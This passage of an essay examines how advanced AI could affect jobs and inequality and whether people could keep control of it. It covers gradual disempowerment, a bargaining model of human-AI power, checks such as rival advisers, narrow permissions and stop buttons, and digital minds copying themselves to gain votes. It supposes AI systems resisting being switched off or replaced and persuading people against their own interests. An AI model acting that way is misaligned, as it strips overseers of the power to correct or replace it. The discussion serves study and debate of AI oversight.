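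The clearest warning is in young people's employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Some of the gap appeared before generative AI, and it shrinks when the researchers account for education, so they don't claim that AI caused it.

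Bertheau (2026) reports in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors* that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. Canada shows the opposite pattern. The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those where AI could most easily replace people (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

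The drop in job openings hasn't clearly raised unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026, even when they counted those who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Some graduates may have taken jobs less exposed to AI.

These figures can't test Restrepo's model, which describes a world where AI can do everything. But they suggest that wages may be a poor early warning, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were hiring fewer beginners rather than cutting their base pay.

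### If most income came from owning machines

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. Capital used to need workers, so when there were more hammers than people to swing them, each hammer became less valuable and each worker more valuable. This limited how much richer owners could become than workers. That limit disappears if machines can swing the hammers too.

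Suppose that capital earns 10% a year and two families start with equal fortunes and no wages. One family reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests 50%. The first family is about six and a half times as rich as the second after 50 years, and 42 times as rich after 100. According to Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, Trammell and Patel also worried that ordinary people could not buy shares in many AI companies because the companies were private. Listing them on a stock exchange would solve this only for people with money to invest.

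Trammell and Patel call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds by separating the issues in their argument, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Wear matters because owners can't spend money they need to replace old chips. If capital earns $80 of every $100 but $40 goes on replacements, workers' $20 is a third of the $60 people can spend or save, rather than a fifth of the full $100.

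Economists often object that taxing capital hurts workers by reducing investment. This objection is weaker in the long run of Restrepo's model, where wages no longer rise with computing power. A heavy tax would still slow growth, leaving less to share later.

Another reply is that inequality may matter less if machines can make whatever people want. The technology analyst Ben Thompson raised this possibility, according to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026). Abundance would greatly help people who now lack food or medicine, but it would not create more beachfront land, which would still go to the highest bidder.

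If the economy grew enough, redistribution could require only a low tax. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the extra output. If the economy grew from $100 to $1,000 while wages stayed at $50, a 5% tax on the other $950 would raise $47.50, nearly enough to double workers' incomes. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

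Taxes within rich countries would do little for people elsewhere. Poor countries have often grown by attracting factories with low wages, but Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that this catch-up growth could end. A country with few data centers would have little AI income to tax, and its workers would have less to offer countries with many.

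## Whether people could stay in control

Taxing the owners of machines would help people only if people could still get their governments to do it. Musk expects people to lose that kind of power soon. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether he was sure humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely", he replied (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He seems to have meant that human control was unlikely, because he added that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of far more intelligent beings.

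His argument has two premises:

1. AI will soon be far more intelligent than all humans combined.
2. Beings with far less intelligence can't stay in charge of beings with far more.

If both premises are true, humans will not stay in charge. But premise 2 is false if "less intelligence" means a smaller share of the thinking. The chief executive of a company with 100,000 employees does about 0.001% of its thinking and can still close a division or dismiss its managers. People would not lose control just because they did only 1% of the thinking.

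The premise is more plausible if it means a gap in ability, as the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. But people build AI, train it and own the buildings it runs in, so they start with advantages that chimpanzees never had over people. Musk's argument therefore also has to assume that people will lose these advantages or give them up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes control as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. By this standard, a city that lets AI run its buses for ten years is still in control if it can change the routes or hire another operator. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to get it back.

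The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). AI systems could rule over people, leave them unable to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Musk's forecast is about the third kind, and it could come true even if people were rich and free to run their own lives.

### How people direct experts who know more than they do

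People already depend on agents who know much more than they do. A home seller, for example, usually knows less about the market than the estate agent. If the agent's commission is 1.5%, an extra $10,000 on the price earns her only $150, so she has little reason to wait for a better offer. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). They found that agents selling their own homes got 3.7% more than clients got for similar homes, and kept their homes on the market about nine and a half days longer. The clients lost money because they knew less, but they still decided whether to sell.

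Patients are in a weaker position, because they often can't tell even afterward whether they needed a treatment. In *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services* (1993), Gianfranco Domenighetti and colleagues found that the general population of a Swiss canton had nearly every common operation studied more often than doctors did. Doctors may have needed less surgery than other people, but surgeons also earned a fee for each operation, and patients who were doctors could better judge which ones to refuse.

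Voters can direct officials without knowing how to do their jobs, as long as someone else checks the work. Brazil's federal government has chosen towns by lottery and audited their spending. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan report in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) that corrupt mayors were less likely to win reelection if the audit came out before the vote. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station to spread the news.

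Shareholders also rely on auditors, and on their own power to replace a company's directors. Auditing fails when the auditor has reasons to please the managers. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit.

These arrangements work because the less informed side can check some results, hear from rival experts, dismiss the agent or give the agent a stake in the outcome. A much larger gap in ability would affect each of these safeguards differently.

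People can check the results of a system far more capable than they are if checking is much easier than doing the work. A small program confirmed Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and residents can see that a bridge has collapsed without knowing any engineering. It is harder to check a pension policy whose effects take 40 years to appear, especially if the system that designed the policy also collects the statistics.

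Rival AI advisers could help people who can't check an AI's advice themselves. Suppose an adviser recommends a harmful plan and each of five rivals has a 50% chance of spotting the harm. If their errors are unrelated, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot will miss it half the time. A government that wants useful disagreement therefore needs different models from competing developers, and people who understand the dispute well enough to act on it.

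The power to dismiss an agent depends on having a replacement. If AI companies competed and their systems didn't resist, people could switch from one company to another, however clever the systems were. Dismissing all AI at once would be much harder if hospitals and power grids could no longer run without it.

Shared interests don't require people to understand anything, so they could in principle last however large the gap in intelligence becomes. But they protect people's welfare more than their control. A good parent and a toddler both want the toddler to be healthy, so the parent has the toddler vaccinated without giving the toddler a say.

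### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because all three need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no large society has ever done without human work.

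Companies need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend. If machines do the work and labor's share of income shrinks, most people have less influence over what companies produce. Companies could increasingly sell to one another and to AI systems that buy things on somebody's behalf. A firm that kept people involved in its decisions would be slower than its competitors, so even managers who valued human judgment would be under pressure to remove it.

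Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. An ideology that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would not last long, because its followers would die. AI systems could keep producing and spreading ideas that were bad for people, even if no one was left healthy enough to repeat them. If people also got most of their news, entertainment and friendship from AI, it would help shape what they wanted.

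Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This gives even harsh rulers some reason to keep people alive, educated and unwilling to revolt. A government that raised its money from data centers and used AI for its offices and police would have less reason to do so. People might keep the vote, but laws could become so complicated that only AI systems understood them.

Each of these losses makes the others more likely. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for looser rules and pay for media coverage that makes them seem sensible. Voters persuaded by this coverage elect politicians who loosen the rules further, and the company grows richer. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to secure enough resources to survive.

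Countries with a lot of oil give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Many have given their citizens little say. Norway has remained a democracy, but its institutions were already strong when it found oil in 1969, and it still needed Norwegians to work, run the government and serve in the army. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a government stops needing its citizens in one way, but AI could make it possible for a government not to need them at all.

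A bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Institutions that rest on people's bargaining power then protect them only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share people need

Suppose people need 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI would lose 20% by doing without people and another 3% in a conflict, people can easily bargain for 5%. If AI would lose only 1% by doing without people, the total falls to 4% and they can't.

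Economic growth could reduce the share of the economy needed to support people. In this example, if the economy grew tenfold and people's needs stayed the same, they would need only 0.5%, and the cost of conflict alone would be enough to protect them. But AI could also outbid people for land and energy, which would raise the cost of what people need. The only other protection in the model is laws that continue to bind AI after people have lost their bargaining power.

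### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages would not make people as a whole poor. Unless AI systems could own property, all the income would go to the people who owned the machines. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. People with money would also decide which films, AI friends and news services succeeded, even if AI made all of them.

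The weakness of this reply is that property and taxes both depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but an owner with no useful skill would have nothing to fall back on if the state stopped protecting her shares. Formal authority can also outlast real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. However, Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, which executed him in 1649, so people with formal authority may resist long before they lose real power.

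Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few people take power from everyone else. If the technical problem of aligning AI with human goals had been solved, leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers that could warn them they were about to lose control. There would also be few enough leaders to agree on a response. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

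This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but most people could still lose it to a few others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that people with a near monopoly on obedient, superhuman AI could take control of everyone else by force or persuasion. Dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army and bureaucracy would remove this check.

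Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might get them more of what they want. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But children grow up, and until then other adults can hold their guardians to account. If nobody can tell whether an AI guardian is doing its job well, people have to be right about its goals before handing over decisions.

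Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how societies react. People may form political movements, refuse to use a technology or pass laws against it. They can act on expectations alone, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause a run on it. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

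The point about resistance is right, and the new rules at STOC are a small example of an institution changing quickly. But people have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them. A general strike can stop an economy only if it runs on human work. Davidson expects that society will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then. Davidson is right that understanding will improve, but society's power to respond may be shrinking at the same time.

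### Why ability isn't the same as power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case that people can keep control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their prehistoric ancestors, despite having nearly the same biology, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in the same way. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help, and they expect skilled people to keep forecasting nearly as well as is possible.

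Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing. But a capable system gains power only if people give it access to money, machines or other systems. A hospital that uses an AI to pay its bills, for example, can limit it to approved suppliers and payments under $10,000, and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. A more intelligent AI would still have the same permissions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

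Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that alerts people to unusual behavior, and systems that stop safely when something goes wrong to having a person approve every decision. An official who had to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, barely enough to read it. She would end up approving them without real review, or her office would lose out to one that skipped this step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

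This case depends partly on people with AI being about as good as AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this isn't true in chess, where a person can hardly do better than follow the machine's choices. They attribute this to the need for speed and predict that few real tasks have the same constraint. Their prediction about forecasting has held up so far, because AI has matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. In July 2026, though, an AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

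Their other prediction looks shakier. They said AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a human or an AI model tried to influence their answers. The AI was better at talking them into wrong answers, which cost them money. The experiment doesn't refute the prediction, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. But the model was already old by 2026.

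Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favor control, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. This incentive works less well when other people, rather than the company using the AI, bear the losses, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators would then have to step in. A review published by O'Reilly says they only touch on the risks of scale. A prejudiced manager rejects job applicants one at a time, while a single faulty system could reject them at thousands of companies before anyone noticed the pattern.

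The permissions argument holds as long as people keep the permissions narrow, but wider ones are often profitable. A rival hospital that let its AI sign contracts and set budgets might save more money, and each new permission could look reasonable by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can keep control of very capable systems, but competition could still lead them to give it up.

Armies face the strongest pressure of this kind, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave them out of their analysis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that failing to adopt a better system can seem irresponsible to a country's defenders. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since everyone is safer if the other side's soldiers can disobey. In September 1983, a Soviet computer warned of incoming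 American missiles. The officer Stanislav Petrov had less information than the satellites were supposed to provide, but he had time to doubt the warning and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

### Decisions that come too fast

That kind of time may become scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change happening in ten years, as if people had lived through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

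Elections would also fall behind. A four-year term would bring as much technological change as 40 years do now, so voters would get one election to respond to changes that now span ten. AI advisers could summarize the choices, but people would still read, argue and change their minds at the usual speed.

Stock markets show that people can govern a process too fast for them to follow. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, while trading programs bought and sold within fractions of a second. During the fall, a safety rule that people had written beforehand automatically paused trading in an important futures contract at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds. No person could have made that decision in time. Prices began to recover soon afterward.

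Rules like this work because an exchange can stop all its traders at once. Two rival countries would need a treaty, and each would have to believe the other was obeying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest countries could build the limits into their automated armies in a way the other side could verify. But the same technology could make a bad treaty permanent, even if both countries came to regret it. A pause also gives people only as much time as they choose to take, so they would need to agree in advance which decisions were important enough to pause for.

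### Votes for minds that can be copied

Digital minds could one day ask for a share of political control too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. One difficulty is that software is easy to copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each copy got a vote, most political power would go to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest.

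About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If a digital voter copied itself and the number of copies doubled every hour, they would outnumber those voters in 28 hours, given enough chips. Running 155 million copies would take about 217,000 H100-equivalents if each needed only the small amount of computing power that Shiller assumes for a mind. That is an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain, it would take 155 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as existed in mid-2026. Hardware would slow such a takeover of the electorate, but anyone who could afford the chips could buy large numbers of votes this way.

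All copies of a mind could instead share one vote. Copying would then give no political advantage, but a thousand copies that had lived separate lives for 20 years might reasonably object to having a thousandth of a vote each. A country could also reserve a fixed share of seats for digital minds or limit how many anyone may create. Every such rule that protects the human majority gives digital minds less than equal votes or less freedom to reproduce.

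If digital minds have no experiences, there is little reason to give them votes. But if people had to decide before knowing whether digital minds have experiences, they would risk either excluding billions of beings with real interests or giving control to the companies that own the servers. Letting only humans vote wouldn't guarantee that people stayed in control either, because voters could all ask the same few AI systems how to vote.

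### How much thinking agency requires

A person who relies on AI for most of her thinking might not give anything up if the AI is part of her mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. He always has it with him, can use it easily, automatically trusts its contents, and accepted each fact when he wrote it down.

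Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always thought with tools, so the work a machine does need not reduce human thinking. He points to the Go professionals who became more inventive after AI beat them. He also thinks people will need to learn when to trust these systems and when to question them. If Clark is right, a person who did 1% of the work could be part of a thinking system that did all of it, and it would be hard to separate the human share from the digital one.

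The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. Kim Sterelny's worry is more practical. Many of the tools people think with are shared, unlike Otto's notebook, and other people can tamper with them. Ryan Timms and David Spurrett call tools that shape a person's thinking for somebody else's benefit "hostile scaffolding", and give slot machines as an example.

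Sterelny's worry is especially serious for AI because a company can change an assistant overnight for millions of users, perhaps to recommend its own products, whereas Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it. Users who trust the assistant automatically are less likely to notice the change. Their trust also helps the assistant meet one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, so it could be part of a person's mind and still work against her.

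Whether the assistant counts as part of her mind therefore doesn't settle whether she is in control. For that she needs agency, the ability to set her own ends, act on reasons she can assess, and refuse. She can have all of this without doing most of the thinking. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has an AI that understands the disease far better than she or any doctor does. It tells her that one treatment would probably give her five more months, most of them in the hospital, and that without it she could spend two months at home. Although she did almost none of the medical thinking, she makes the decision herself, refusing the treatment because she wants to be at her granddaughter's wedding in six weeks.

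The choice would not have been hers if the AI had hidden the second option or spent a year persuading her that weddings don't matter. One test is whether the outcome would have changed if she had wanted something different. By the same test, if a city's residents vote for more parks and the AI planner's next plan has just as much parking as before, their vote has made no difference. If the planner had first convinced them that they liked parking, the plan would match their wishes, but that would not be good evidence that they were in control.

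A public needs more than a patient does, because its members want different things. They need a way to argue about goals, a few institutions that can demand reasons, and people with the authority to say no. Most citizens can leave the details to others, as they already do with monetary policy, but somebody has to understand enough to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong. That will be harder if people lose their skills or, like mathematicians with the Riemann proof, have results they can't yet explain.

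### Goals, judgment and the backstop

Setting goals is the most durable role for people because it doesn't require them to be better than AI at anything. A woman with terminal cancer is the best authority on how she wants to spend her last months, however much smarter AI becomes. But goals are rarely complete. "Reduce traffic deaths" could mean building safer roads or banning cars, and whoever fills in the details makes much of the decision. If AI systems do that, they could make nearly all the choices that matter, with people setting goals in name only.

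People can judge results well when they experience them directly, such as whether their knees hurt less or their street is quieter, or when a simple check is reliable, as in mathematics. For an economic plan or a new form of government, they would mostly be judging what AI systems told them about the results. Altman's idea that a person will "stand behind decisions" has the same limit, because someone who takes the blame for a decision she can't assess gives customers a person to sue but doesn't improve the decision.

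Musk's "backstop" could mean a reserve in case the machines fail. Brains and chips have different weaknesses, so human minds would keep working if a software fault or a solar storm shut down data centers. But if AI had been doing 99% of the thinking, people who doubled their efforts could replace only about 1% of what was lost. They could keep water and food supplies going if they had practiced and kept the necessary equipment. A digital system might also find spare computers of a different design cheaper as a backup, and it wouldn't need eight billion people as a reserve.

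A backstop could also be a person with the power to stop the machines. That person would need warnings they could understand, enough time to act, a society that could manage for a while without the system, and the willingness to use their power. Musk told Minton Beddoes that even with a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thinks the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. But a stop button is for the less likely outcomes, and he said in the same answer that the risk from AI and robots is "not zero".
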